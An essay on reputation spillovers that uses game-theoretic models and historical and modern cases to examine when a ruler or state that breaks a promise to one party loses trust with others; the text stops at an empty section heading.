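# Reputation spillovers: how breaking a commitment to one party affects a ruler's standing with others

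## A ruler with many counterparts, one of them no longer needed

A reputation spillover occurs when a ruler breaks a promise to one party and loses trust or cooperation from others it has not injured. A "ruler" here is any actor so powerful that no outside authority can force it to keep its commitments. Medieval kings and modern states that borrow abroad fit this definition, as would a sufficiently powerful AI system. A ruler's counterparts are the parties to whom it makes commitments, such as lenders, foreign investors, allies and groups of subjects. If the ruler defaults on a loan or seizes property it had sworn to protect, the injured counterpart can usually do little except stop dealing with it.

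If a ruler breaks a commitment, the counterpart can stop dealing with it, but this hurts the ruler only if it still wants something from that counterpart. If the counterpart is a lender with no more money to lend, or an ally whose army has dwindled, the ruler loses nothing and keeps whatever it gained by the breach. The ruler may still keep its promise to such a counterpart if breaking it would alarm creditors, allies or subjects whom the ruler does need.

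Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, describes a case in which that shelter failed. In medieval England the church forbade Christians to charge one another interest, while the crown barred Jews from almost every business with Christians except lending, and taxed what they earned. By one estimate, these taxes yielded about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, perhaps a seventh of royal revenue, though that fraction may be too high. While the income lasted, kings protected the lenders and helped them collect their debts, since seizing the loans would have ended the taxes. Then Italian lenders established themselves. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, more confiscatory taxes followed, and in 1290 Edward I expelled the impoverished community that remained. By then the crown was giving up little. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations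 by the Medieval State*, cites a rough figure of at most £6,000 for Jewish wealth around 1274, when Italian merchants were buying more than £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year.

Barzel concedes that the evidence is spotty, and anti-Semitism apparently played a part in the expulsion. It is puzzling that the Italians kept lending to a king who was stripping other lenders of their property. Barzel infers that the Italians did not think they faced the same danger, and adds, "The reason, however, eludes me."

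### The condition for keeping faith

When a ruler still needs a counterpart, game theorists explain the ruler's good faith by their repeated dealings. A ruler who expected to meet a lender only once would borrow and not repay, but one who expects to borrow every year may repay just to keep getting loans. The ruler's reputation is bilateral if only the injured counterpart withdraws after a breach. Veitch calls such an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it only while continuing is worth more than ending it, and the victim of a violation can only respond by ending it.

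The weight of the later loans depends on the discount factor, δ, the value the ruler puts today on one unit received next year. With δ = 0.8, a unit next year is worth 0.8 now and a unit the year after is worth 0.64. A unit in every future year is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which sums to δ/(1 − δ). This sum, called γ, equals 4 when δ = 0.8. δ can reflect both impatience and the risk that dealings will end for outside reasons, as it does in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship* (Levin 2002), which applies the same reasoning to a firm and its workers. A king who would give up 5% to have his money a year sooner, and who has a one-in-six chance each year of losing the throne, has a δ of about 0.8.

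Let g be the ruler's one-off gain from the breach, and v the yearly value of the injured counterpart, net of what a replacement would supply. Under bilateral reputation, the ruler keeps its word when g ≤ γv. If v is zero, the condition fails for any gain, however patient the ruler is, because γv is then zero whatever the value of γ. Avner Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* proves this for medieval trading cities. At the volume of trade that yields the most in total, one trader more or less makes almost no difference to the city's revenue. The city can therefore cheat a few traders, save the cost of protecting them and lose nothing later, however much it values the future.

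The other counterparts enter through a second term. Let V be their combined yearly value to the ruler, and s the share of V that the ruler loses for good after the breach. The ruler keeps faith when

g ≤ γ(v + s·V)

Suppose a ruler could gain 10 by seizing the property of a counterpart that will be worth nothing to it from now on (g = 10, v = 0). The ruler has nine other counterparts, each worth 3 a year, so V = 27, and its δ is 0.8. If none of the nine would leave in response, the ruler seizes the property. If all nine would leave for good, it would lose 4 × 27 = 108. The promise holds only if s exceeds 10/108, or about 9%. Each of the nine accounts for 11% of V, so the ruler would keep its promise even if only one of them would leave for good.

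The threshold is as low as 9% only if the ruler is patient and the loss is permanent. At δ = 0.25, the ruler loses only 9 even if all nine others leave, so no reaction of theirs can protect the tenth. Short memories matter nearly as much. If the others come back after two years, the ruler loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 for each yearly unit at stake, instead of 4, and s must exceed 26%. The same arithmetic applies to a government that has two years left in office and no interest in what its successors inherit. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, makes this objection to legal scholars who treat a state as one long-lived person guarding its good name. The state may last indefinitely, but the people deciding whether to break the treaty will not be there to bear most of the losses.

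The inequality also ignores that if any breach drives everyone away, a ruler that means to break one promise might as well break them all. Levin's version accounts for this. Under bilateral contracts, the discounted future value of each relationship must at least cover the present cost of what was promised in it. Under a multilateral contract, where every worker treats any breach as a reason to withdraw goodwill, only the total future value has to cover the total cost. A relationship that would fail by itself can then survive if the others have enough value to spare, which is the protection a dispensable counterpart needs. In the example, a ruler able to seize 10 from each of its ten counterparts would gain 100 and lose 108, so the promises would still hold, but only narrowly.

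### Inference and punishment

So the dispensable counterpart's safety depends on s, which depends on why counterparts who have lost nothing would leave. One possible reason is that they have learned something about the ruler from the breach, perhaps that it is short of money or less scrupulous than it seemed, and now expect worse treatment themselves. The other reason is that they are carrying out a threat to punish the breach, and would do so even if they had learned nothing new.

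Game theorists use the word "reputation" in two senses, as Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games*. In the first, the counterparts know the ruler's character. Everyone expects cooperation to continue until somebody breaches and to stop afterwards, and "losing one's reputation" just means that cooperation stops. But the same game usually has other equilibria (stable patterns of behavior in which nobody gains by changing course alone) where a breach provokes no such response. In the second sense, the counterparts are unsure of the ruler's type, meaning its hidden disposition to keep or break commitments, and they revise their beliefs as they watch what it does.

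People who draw inferences from a breach give up much less than those who punish it on someone else's behalf. Brewster reports the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's argument that states lose nothing by imposing reputational sanctions, because they simply update their view of how likely the violator is to comply next time. A lender who now thinks the king dishonest protects himself by staying away, whereas one who stays away to avenge somebody else gives up loans he expects to be profitable, and will want to know that his competitors are doing the same. For inference to work, news of the breach only has to reach people who think it is relevant to them.

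Learning and punishment also affect loan prices differently, and Benczur and Ilut (2014), in *Evidence for Relational Contracts in Sovereign Bank Lending*, used this to tell them apart. A bank that has merely learned that a country is a bad risk will raise its rate by enough to cover the risk, while a bank that is punishing the country will charge more than that and earn a surplus. Benczur and Ilut studied the interest margins on bank loans to 36 developing countries between 1973 and 1981. They estimated how much of each margin reflected the risk of future non-payment, using the arrears that later occurred and what lenders could have known when they set the price. Recent repayment trouble raised the margin even after they accounted for this risk, and most of its effect was punishment. They calculate that the extra charge was large enough to keep a country paying on time if its discount factor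 was at least 0.89.

This is good evidence that lenders punish default, but it does not show how large s is. The margins show what each country paid in a given year, but not which banks charged it. The surplus may have gone to the lenders hurt by the earlier default, in which case the punishment was bilateral and a lender the country no longer needed would have gained nothing from it.

### Three answers to what determines the share lost

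Some economists hold that a breach makes everyone warier of the ruler. In *Models of Sovereign Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1998) build a model of general reputation, in which a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in the rest. On that view, s can be large even when the victim was worth nothing, because people are alarmed by the ruler's character.

A more skeptical view is that each counterpart judges only its own case. Brewster, following George Downs and Michael Jones, points out that a government may break a treaty because it dislikes that treaty's aims, so its partners in other treaties learn very little from the breach. Some of them might even be reassured, which would make s negative. (Guzman takes a position in between, comparing the damage to ripples on a lake that weaken as they spread.) If the skeptics are right, a ruler can also lower s on purpose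 by keeping its counterparts apart. Levin describes how Microsoft, in the 1980s and 1990s, gave long-serving temporary workers orange badges instead of the blue ones regular staff had, and did not invite them to the company picnic. The head of a firm that supplied some of these workers explained that people who know an arrangement is temporary do not feel betrayed when it ends.

The remaining view is that other parties' alarm restrains a ruler only when they can act together, as medieval merchants did through guilds that could call an embargo and discipline members who ignored it. On this view, s depends less on what people believe about the ruler than on whether anyone can organize them.

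The English case counts against the idea that a breach warns everyone, unless the Italians were careless. It is compatible with both of the other views. The Italians may have reasoned that a Christian king would treat Christian lenders differently, or they may have been uneasy but had no organization through which to act together with the Jewish lenders, even if they had wanted to.

Better evidence comes from comparing injured counterparts with uninjured ones after the same breach. Fuentes and Saravia (2006), in *Sovereign Defaulters*, did this for foreign direct investment. They used records from the Paris Club, where creditor governments renegotiate debts, to identify which countries each defaulter had failed to pay. They found that investment from those countries fell afterwards, but saw no sign of a fall from other countries, as one would expect if each counterpart judges only its own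 case. Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, made the same comparison for trade and found that trade with creditor countries fell no more than trade with others. A general fall might mean that every counterpart had taken warning, but it might equally mean that the defaulter's economy was in trouble. Fuentes and Saravia raise this objection to studies that look only at total flows.

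After a breach, uninjured counterparts may leave because they infer that the ruler could break commitments to them too, or because an organization tells them to. If they leave separately, without anyone telling them to, and return once the risk seems to have passed, they are acting on their own inference. If they leave only where some body can order them to, and give up business they consider safe, organization explains their departure. The clearest evidence would come from comparing similar breaches by the same ruler before and after its counterparts organized.

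Edward I relied for two decades on an Italian merchant company, the Ricciardi of Lucca, which handled a sum equal to about half his ordinary income. When war with France broke out in 1294 and the company could not produce the money he needed, he seized its assets and recovered around £50,000. Before the break he had probably borrowed at about 15% a year, according to VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I*, and afterwards there are examples of 40% and 150%. Alarm among other lenders may explain some of the increase, but the new lenders had less money, credit was already scarce, and the king had also seized the assets of other merchant companies, so some lenders had suffered losses themselves. By 1299 he had a new long-term banker, the Frescobaldi of Florence. The clearest sign of a spillover came from the bank's own depositors. The Frescobaldi complained that news of the arrangement had started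 a run on them, and Edward promised £10,000 in compensation.

The historical record is also biased, because a threat that works is never carried out. Benczur and Ilut note that the punishment for default is a threat of this kind in most models of sovereign debt. The breaches historians can study are therefore weighted towards those a ruler expected to get away with, and the s they reveal is probably lower than the s that deterred other rulers from breaking their commitments. Henry III may have turned on the Jewish lenders partly because he could already see that the Italians would stay.

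## The view that a breach against one warns everyone

This view grew out of the question of why governments repay foreign lenders who have little legal power to make them. Courts may refuse to hear a suit against a foreign government, and even a favorable judgment is hard to collect. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, argued that governments repay because they will want to borrow again. The borrower they have in mind borrows when the harvest fails and repays when the harvest is good, so its people's consumption varies less than its income. If it refuses to repay, nobody lends to it again, and it must get through the next failed harvest without credit.

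This penalty limits how much anyone can safely lend. The gain from defaulting grows with the debt, while the penalty, losing all later borrowing, stays the same. Eaton and Gersovitz define a country's credit ceiling as the debt at which the two are equal. When income swings predictably between high and low, wider swings raise the ceiling because the country needs credit more. A country that will have only one spell of borrowing has a ceiling of zero, since it will default as soon as its repayments exceed its new loans. Charging defaulters a higher interest rate cannot replace the penalty, because a government that does not intend to repay does not care what rate it has promised.

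### A defaulter with savings

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued instead that a reputation for repayment cannot support loans to small countries, which must rest on direct sanctions such as interference with the defaulter's trade. Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, explain that this result holds only if debt is the government's sole relationship and the government can earn the market return on savings abroad whatever it has done in the past.

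Suppose a country's income alternates between 80 in bad years and 120 in good years, and the interest rate is 5%. The country borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the good year that follows, so it consumes 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. Then, in a good year, it defaults on the 21 it owes and deposits 19.05 in a foreign bank, which leaves it 100.95 to consume. The deposit grows to 20 by the bad year, when the country withdraws it and consumes 100, as before. If it repeats this, it consumes 1.95 more in every good year than it did while repaying, and no less in bad years. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, note that such a country no longer needs a lender, only someone who will accept its deposits.

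The calculation works for a loan of any size, so lenders who foresee the default will not lend. Real harvests do not alternate so neatly, and two bad years in a row would empty the account. But the country could buy insurance against bad harvests and pay the premium in advance, so the insurer would not need to trust it. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, another paper on the same problem, suggests that foreign institutions would have little reason to turn down a customer who pays up front, except perhaps the angry banks holding the bad debts.

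In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), v falls to zero on the day of the default because the country's own savings replace the lenders. Alarming every other bank in the world would not deter the country, because it no longer needs credit from any of them. If banks are its only other counterparts, V is therefore zero as well.

Eaton and Gersovitz anticipated part of this objection. They thought a defaulter's deposits abroad might be confiscated, which would leave it to hoard gold that earns no interest or to build irrigation dams. In late 1979, banks impounded Iranian balances to offset what Iran owed them. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, show that if bankers can also default on what they owe, a government gets lasting benefits from staying on good terms with them, and its reputation can then support a large debt. Tomz and Wright, citing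 work by Manuel Amador, add that leaders in politically unstable countries may be unwilling to save as the argument requires. These are good reasons to doubt that many governments can do without their lenders, but they do not explain why a government that could do without them would still repay.

### Distrust that reaches a partner the ruler needs

Bulow and Rogoff themselves suggested that reputation might support debt if a government had several relationships and distrust could spread between them. *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Kehoe and Cole 1997) develops this idea by distinguishing transient benefits from enduring ones. Bankers give only transient benefits to a government that can save, and such benefits cannot support borrowing. But governments have many relationships that depend on trust. If a default also damages a relationship with enduring benefits, the fear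 of losing them can support a large amount of debt.

An enduring relationship has to provide something the ruler cannot replace with savings or buy from strangers for cash. A foreign mining company whose engineers must return every year might provide this. Tomz and Wright point out that direct investors often bring scarce skills and equipment, so a competitor may be unable to replace a company that leaves.

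The relationship does not have to be very valuable to deter default. Suppose the government in the example discounts the future at the market rate of 5%, so that γ is 20. The 1.95 it would save in this and every later good year is worth 21 today, which equals the debt it would escape. A mining company that contributes 1.05 a year, about 1% of national income, is also worth 21. If the company would leave for good after a default, the government gains nothing by defaulting, even though its lenders are worthless to it and the company never lent it anything.

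But the benefits have to last. If the mine will be exhausted in ten years, the company's remaining contributions are worth about 8 and can secure a debt of only that size. With one year left, they can secure a debt of only 1. Lenders who are protected by the ruler's relationship with someone else therefore have to watch how long that relationship is likely to continue.

### What one breach tells an outsider

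A mining company loses nothing when the government defaults on a debt to a bank. It may still leave the country, because it does not know what sort of government it is dealing with, and the default suggests that the government might break its commitments to the company too.

Take 100 rulers, of whom 80 are trustworthy. Trustworthy rulers break 5% of their promises, perhaps because of wars or bad harvests, and the other 20 break half of theirs. If each ruler makes one promise, 4 of the trustworthy rulers will break it and so will 10 of the rest. Only 4 of the 14 promise-breakers are trustworthy, or about 29%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

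P(trustworthy | breach) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 0.29

So one breach cuts the estimate from 80% to 29%, and the chance that the ruler will break its next promise rises from 14% to 37%. Keeping a promise has a weaker effect. It would have raised the estimate only from 80% to 88%, and after a breach the ruler must keep four promises in a row to bring the estimate back above 80%.

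This calculation depends on neither the victim's value to the ruler nor the observer's own losses. An investor who has never met the injured lender should arrive at the same 29% as the lender, and need not be angry or organized to do so.

People may learn more from a breach against a dispensable partner than from one against a valuable partner, because even untrustworthy rulers have selfish reasons to treat valuable partners well. Suppose untrustworthy rulers break promises to valuable partners 6% of the time and trustworthy rulers do so 5% of the time. A breach against a valuable partner then lowers the estimated chance that the ruler is trustworthy only from 80% to 77%, since the cause was probably a misfortune that could have happened to either kind of ruler.

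This view assumes that trustworthiness is a single trait, and that a ruler who cheats a bank is therefore more likely to cheat a mining company.

### Why an untrustworthy ruler might behave well

The untrustworthy rulers in the example break half their promises regardless of who is watching. More calculating rulers would notice how much each breach hurts them and would imitate the trustworthy ones. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), which originated independently, show how far this imitation can go.

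Both start from a puzzle posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. The owner of a chain store has branches in many towns and faces one possible competitor in each, town after town. When a competitor enters, the owner can share the market or start a price war, which is worse for both of them. Selten's reasoning implies that fighting the early competitors would not scare off the later ones, though it seems obvious that it should. The owner will not fight in the last town, because there are no later competitors to deter. A price war in the second-last town therefore cannot deter anyone, so the owner will not fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Even if the owner had fought every competitor so far, the next would still expect to share the market.

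Selten's argument depends on everyone knowing that price wars hurt the owner. Kreps and Wilson let competitors suspect that the owner might be "strong", meaning one who enjoys price wars. A strong owner always fights, so an owner who gives in once is exposed as "weak", and every competitor enters from then on. The weak owner therefore fights the early competitors at a loss to seem strong.

The suspicion can be very small. Suppose a competitor gains ½ by entering a town peacefully and loses ½ in a price war. With n towns left, including its own, the competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of facing a strong owner is greater than (½)ⁿ. With ten towns left, this threshold is 1 in 1,024. Even if competitors put the chance at one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten towns remain, because they know that a weak owner would fight them too. If they put it at one in ten, a weak owner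 may start giving in only in the last four towns.

Kreps and Wilson wrote about toughness, but they thought the same analysis would apply to contract negotiations and international diplomacy. For a ruler, the strong type would always keep its word, and the weak type would break it whenever that was to its advantage. As long as many dealings lie ahead, the weak ruler keeps its promises too, because a single breach would reveal its type.

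The competitors in these models are dispensable because the owner meets each of them only once. Milgrom and Roberts stress that losses from fighting one rival may never be recovered in that rival's own market, and that the owner accepts them because of what other people will infer. In the inequality, v is zero in every town, so the owner's whole incentive comes from s·V. Kreps and Wilson add that, when only the owner's character is in doubt, it doesn't matter whether the owner faces many competitors once each or one competitor many times. If that carries over to rulers, a stranger the ruler will never meet again is as safe as a regular partner.

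The stranger's safety still depends on the ruler's patience. If keeping one competitor out is worth twice what a price war costs, a weak owner with a discount factor below one third gives in at the first challenge. It also depends on observers treating a single lapse as proof of bad character. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they chose a model in which reputation is easily shattered, and that reputation's power "seems to be positively related to its fragility." In the Bayes example, where trustworthy rulers sometimes fail, a breach does less damage to the ruler's reputation, so he has less reason to avoid one.

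Kreps and Wilson also acknowledge that small changes in what the competitors suspect change their results greatly, and that game theory does not determine which suspicions people will have. They credit Paul Milgrom with observing that even if every competitor knows the owner is weak, the owner may go on fighting as long as the competitors are unsure whether the others know it. Similarly, a ruler could still have a public reputation worth protecting after each party has privately stopped believing in it.

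### How trust comes back

In the chain-store models, an owner who has been exposed as weak never recovers. Governments do recover, and Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, note that after several debt crises they seemed to regain access to markets faster than in earlier decades. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, explain recovery by assuming that a country's type can change. A "commitment" government never repudiates its whole debt, while an "opportunistic" one defaults whenever it benefits from doing so. Lenders cannot see which type is in office or when one replaces the other. A full default proves that the government is opportunistic, so its reputation (the probability lenders put on its being the commitment type) drops to zero. The government can borrow again at once, but at a higher interest rate.

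In their numerical example, an opportunistic government has a 1% chance each year of giving way to a commitment government, and a commitment government has a 2% chance of giving way to an opportunistic one. After a full default, the country needs about 31 years without another default to be trusted completely. Changes of government alone would raise the probability that a commitment government is in charge to only about 20% in that time. The rest of the increase comes from the lack of defaults. An opportunistic government would probably have defaulted by then, so each year without a default makes a commitment government more likely.

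In Amador and Phelan's model, governments can also cancel part of a debt. Commitment governments are sometimes forced to do this, so a partial default does not prove that a government is opportunistic, but its reputation falls further the more of the debt it cancels. If larger cancellations did not damage its reputation more, an opportunistic government would never choose a small one.

Slow forgiveness of this sort weakens the deterrent only a little. With δ = 0.8, a loss that shrinks evenly to nothing over 31 years is still 84% as large as a permanent one after discounting, because the early years count most. But Amador and Phelan study only lenders, and the lenders in their model cannot see changes of government. If foreign investors could see that the people who defaulted had left office, they might forgive the country much sooner.

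### Breaches should come together

A ruler that loses everyone's trust over one breach might as well break its other promises too. A government that has seized a foreign oil company, for example, gains no trust by continuing to pay its bondholders. As Tomz and Wright put it, a government should commit all its thefts at once, because it gains the most that way and does the same damage to its reputation. If so, a ruler's record should show a long period of good conduct, then broken promises to very different people at about the same time.

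The prediction is clearest when one breach is enough to establish the ruler's character. In the Bayes example, however, a ruler whose standing has fallen to 29% still has a reputation to protect, because a second breach would lower it to 4%. That ruler might be especially careful to keep its other promises. If defaults and seizures do coincide, the reason may be a recession that makes the government desperate for money from any source. It is more informative if they don't coincide, because on this view a government that has already seized the oil company should see no point in making its next bond payment.

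Edward I did not behave as the view predicts, since he expelled the Jewish lenders four years before he seized the Ricciardi's assets. Modern governments have not either. Tomz and Wright find that defaults and expropriations came in alternating waves over much of the twentieth century. Some theorists argue that a default and an expropriation reveal different things about a government. If so, its reputation is not general, and a bondholder can learn much less from an oil company's loss.

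## The view that each counterpart judges only its own case

Some scholars think a ruler has many reputations, each confined to one relationship or one class of counterparts, and that a breach damages only some of them. On this view, when a government seizes an oil company, holders of the government's bonds may reasonably conclude only that it wanted the oil.

### Promises of different value

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, note that the same state keeps some treaties far more reliably than others. If reliability were a trait of national character, a state's record should be much the same across its treaties. They suggest that the cost of keeping a promise rises and falls, and that a state keeps it as long as the relationship is worth more than the cost at the time. For example, a state might have three agreements, worth 2, 5 and 10 a year to it.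 If a recession raises the cost of keeping each to 3, the state breaks the first and keeps the other two. At a cost of 6, it breaks the first two.

A partner should therefore think worse of the state only if the same kind of shock would make the partner's own agreement burdensome to keep and the state values that agreement no more than the one it broke. The partner whose agreement is worth 10 has little reason to worry when the state breaks the one worth 2. Downs and Jones mention an American policymaker who said US credibility was damaged when a few Haitian security men turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince. They doubt that anyone then rushed to reassure Germany, because German officials would never have thought that the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

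Partners sometimes retaliate in an unrelated area, as when the United States threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. Downs and Jones regard this as coercion rather than lost trust, and they distinguish the two by where the partner cuts back cooperation. A partner that has lost trust does so wherever another breach would hurt it most, while one that wants to coerce does so wherever it can hurt the violator most.

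If Downs and Jones are right, what others learn from a breach does almost nothing to protect a dispensable counterpart. The ruler places no value on that relationship, so the only other parties with reason for alarm are those it values just as little, and it loses nothing if they leave. In the inequality g ≤ γ(v + s·V), both v and s are then zero. Downs and Jones themselves find it disconcerting that reputation most helps the parties that need it least.

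Downs and Jones make an exception for newcomers. Suppose you hire a teenager to build a website and he botches it. If you have known him for years, you conclude that he can't program, but you still let him look after your house while you are abroad. You might cancel that arrangement if he has just moved in next door. New states and new regimes are like the new neighbor. Nobody has separate records for them yet, so Downs and Jones expect them to keep their promises more carefully until those records build up.

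### Who broke the promise

Observers also have to decide whom to blame. Brewster discusses the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay under President George W. Bush, which many commentators thought had harmed the United States' reputation for obeying international law. If foreign governments blamed the administration, the next one could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, repair would take a series of more moderate leaders. If they blamed a system of government that leaves presidents very free in wartime, only constitutional change or a long record of restraint would help. Brewster points out that this last kind of reputation hardly restrains anyone, because no single president can do much to change it.

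A newly elected Green government that breaks a trade agreement limiting environmental regulation may well keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Even within one field, partners can be forgiving. Brewster notes that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new human rights treaties.

### Character, circumstances and power

In a 1996 book on states' reputations for resolve, meaning their willingness to risk war, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer gave a psychological reason for doubting that reputations spread. According to *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Mercer argued that people tend to attribute others' unwelcome conduct to character and their welcome conduct to circumstances. An ally that fails to help therefore looks weak by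 nature, while an ally that does help gets little credit because it seems to have had its own reasons. An enemy's retreat is welcome, so its opponent attributes it to circumstances and does not expect another.

Mercer was not writing about broken promises, but the same habit would make people's explanation of a breach depend on whether they gained from it. A merchant who inherits a dispossessed rival's customers would attribute the breach to circumstances, while one who had lent the rival money would blame the king's dishonesty. This is awkward for the view that reputations stay partial, because anyone who dislikes the breach should blame the ruler's character, which the ruler takes into every other relationship. Dale Copeland argued against Mercer that a long-standing ally may count as one of us, and so get the benefit of the doubt. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007)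 disputes Mercer's claim about enemies, using militant Islamists' perceptions of American and Soviet interventions.

Daryl Press, another political scientist, argues in *The Credibility of Power* (2004) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to its record. He examines the crises of the 1930s, when German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it favored Germany, regardless of which promises Britain and France had kept or broken. A counterpart who reasoned this way would consider what the ruler still wanted from it and ignore how the ruler had treated others.

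The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* quotes a passage from Press's later book, in which he reports that the same leaders who ignored their enemies' past conduct assumed that their enemies were studying theirs. Mercer found similar worries. *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes his example of Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility depended on the response to North Korea's attack on the South. Mercer thinks such fears were often mistaken. If rulers share them, a mistaken fear of how others will react may lead them to keep promises even to a counterpart they could do without, but only until some ruler breaks a promise and finds that nobody reacts.

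The main reply is that people infer a state's interests partly from its past conduct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, give the example of Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands. Argentina's foreign minister had inferred from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over its colonies. Those precedents were discussed before the invasion. Once the crisis had begun, Argentine officials merely repeated that Britain did not care enough about the islands to fight, so a historian who read only the crisis records would think the past had played no part.

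Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then examined 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. When they excluded challenges from the country it had yielded to, the increase was still about 60%. Replacing the leader who had backed down made no measurable difference, which counts against Brewster's suggestion that a new government can start afresh. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect on such challenges. Backing down from a fight is different from breaking a promise, but these onlookers seem to have learned from other countries' disputes and applied the lesson mostly to disputes of the same kind.

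### Three kinds of ruler

With only two kinds of ruler, as in the earlier calculation, a breach lowers everyone's trust equally, but adding a third kind changes that. Suppose observers believe that 50% of rulers are faithful and always keep their word, 40% are calculating and keep it only with parties they need, and 10% are faithless and never keep it. If a ruler then breaks its promise to a counterpart it doesn't need, observers can rule out that it is faithful. The probability that it is calculating rises to 80% (0.40/0.50), and the probability that it is faithless rises to 20%.

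An observer whom the ruler needs can expect fair treatment from both faithful and calculating rulers. The breach lowers its chance of fair treatment from 90% to 80%. Once the ruler no longer needs the observer, only a faithful ruler would treat it fairly, and the breach lowers that chance from 50% to zero. For promises that fall due later, the chance of fair treatment depends on how long the observer expects the ruler to need it. The table assumes a 10% chance each year that the ruler will permanently stop needing it.

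| When the promise falls due | Chance of fair treatment before the breach | Chance after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Now, while the ruler needs the observer | 90% | 80% |
| In one year | 86% | 72% |
| In ten years | 64% | 28% |
| After the ruler has stopped needing the observer | 50% | 0% |

So the observer has good reason to go on trading but very little reason to sign a ten-year contract. It should also put less at risk each time. If it gains 1 from fair treatment, it could risk losing up to 9 before the breach but only 4 now. A cloth merchant who used to deliver a year's supply on credit might deliver a month's supply instead, or ask for payment in advance, in which case the ruler's character hardly matters. States also seem to tighten the terms of alliances with unreliable partners, though *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (Mattes 2012) finds that they do so mainly when the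 partners are about equally strong, since weak states worry about unreliable partners but cannot insist on stricter terms.

How much the breach harms the ruler therefore depends on what the ruler wants from everyone else. A ruler that buys grain for cash loses almost nothing, but one that wants a foreign company to dig a mine and wait twenty years for its profits may find no company willing to do so.

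### Pretexts, secrecy and the choice of victim

A ruler can do a good deal to limit what others infer from a breach, for example by offering an excuse. Downs and Jones cite the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, who trace most treaty violations to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Because all of these really happen, a ruler can plausibly claim one of them falsely. Suppose that a genuine emergency would force one faithful ruler in five to break a promise of this kind. If observers cannot tell whether the emergency is real, the chance that the ruler is faithful falls to 17% after the breach instead of zero. Allies may also excuse a breach more readily in hard times than in easy ones. Downs and Jones warn that governments have some control over each of the causes the Chayeses list, so partners who accept such excuses too easily will hear more of them.

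A ruler's excuse can also distinguish the victim from other counterparts. A king who announces that he has punished a lender for fraud implies that honest lenders are safe.

A ruler can also keep the breach quiet. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) point out in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* that many kinds of reputation depend on how publicly people observe the conduct. A humiliation does much less damage if the people who saw it do not know that others saw it too. Secrecy is probably easiest when the victim is unimportant. Downs and Jones remark that information about treaty compliance is often very poor and that much of it comes from the governments themselves, though it tends to be better for the agreements that matter most.

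A ruler that cannot hide a breach can still choose which party to wrong. The safest choice is a party that none of its valuable counterparts resembles in size, religion or line of business. Foreign investors may consider only how the ruler treats investors of their own nationality. On Downs and Jones's account, mainly other small states draw conclusions from how a ruler treats a small state, so a ruler that needs only large states can ignore their alarm.

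### Knowing which class you belong to

This argument holds only if observers are sure that they belong to a different class from the victim. The 10-point fall in the table applies to an observer who is certain that the ruler needs it. Let q be the probability that an observer assigns to being needed. Its estimated chance of fair treatment is 0.5 + 0.4q before the breach and 0.8q after it, a fall of 0.5 − 0.4q. For an observer who is 70% sure of being needed, the chance drops from 78% to 56%, and for one who is only 50% sure, it drops from 70% to 40%. The ruler's assurances won't help much, because a ruler would tell every useful counterpart that it was indispensable.

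Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and dropped the Ricciardi, his Italian bankers, four years later. If he turned on Jewish lenders because they had no more money to give him, the Ricciardi were also at risk of being dropped once their money ran out. Italian bankers in England might have missed this warning if they thought his quarrel was only with Jews.

Observers may also belong to the same class as the victim because the same shock threatens them both. Downs and Jones expect breaches of trade and security agreements to cause the widest alarm because a recession or a war affects so many other promises. They concede that using their theory properly takes a lot of information, since a state must estimate how much its partner values each agreement and what might make each one burdensome to keep. A state that cannot make these estimates may find it safer to treat any breach as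 a warning.

Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that when a state breaks a commitment that restrained its weapons or its use of force, other states worry about their own security as well as whether it will honor its next treaty. They may arm themselves, form alliances against it and refuse it informal help. Blandford adds that the broken commitment makes it easier for them to respond together, because they can all see which limit the state violated.

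## The view that others must be organized before their alarm binds a ruler

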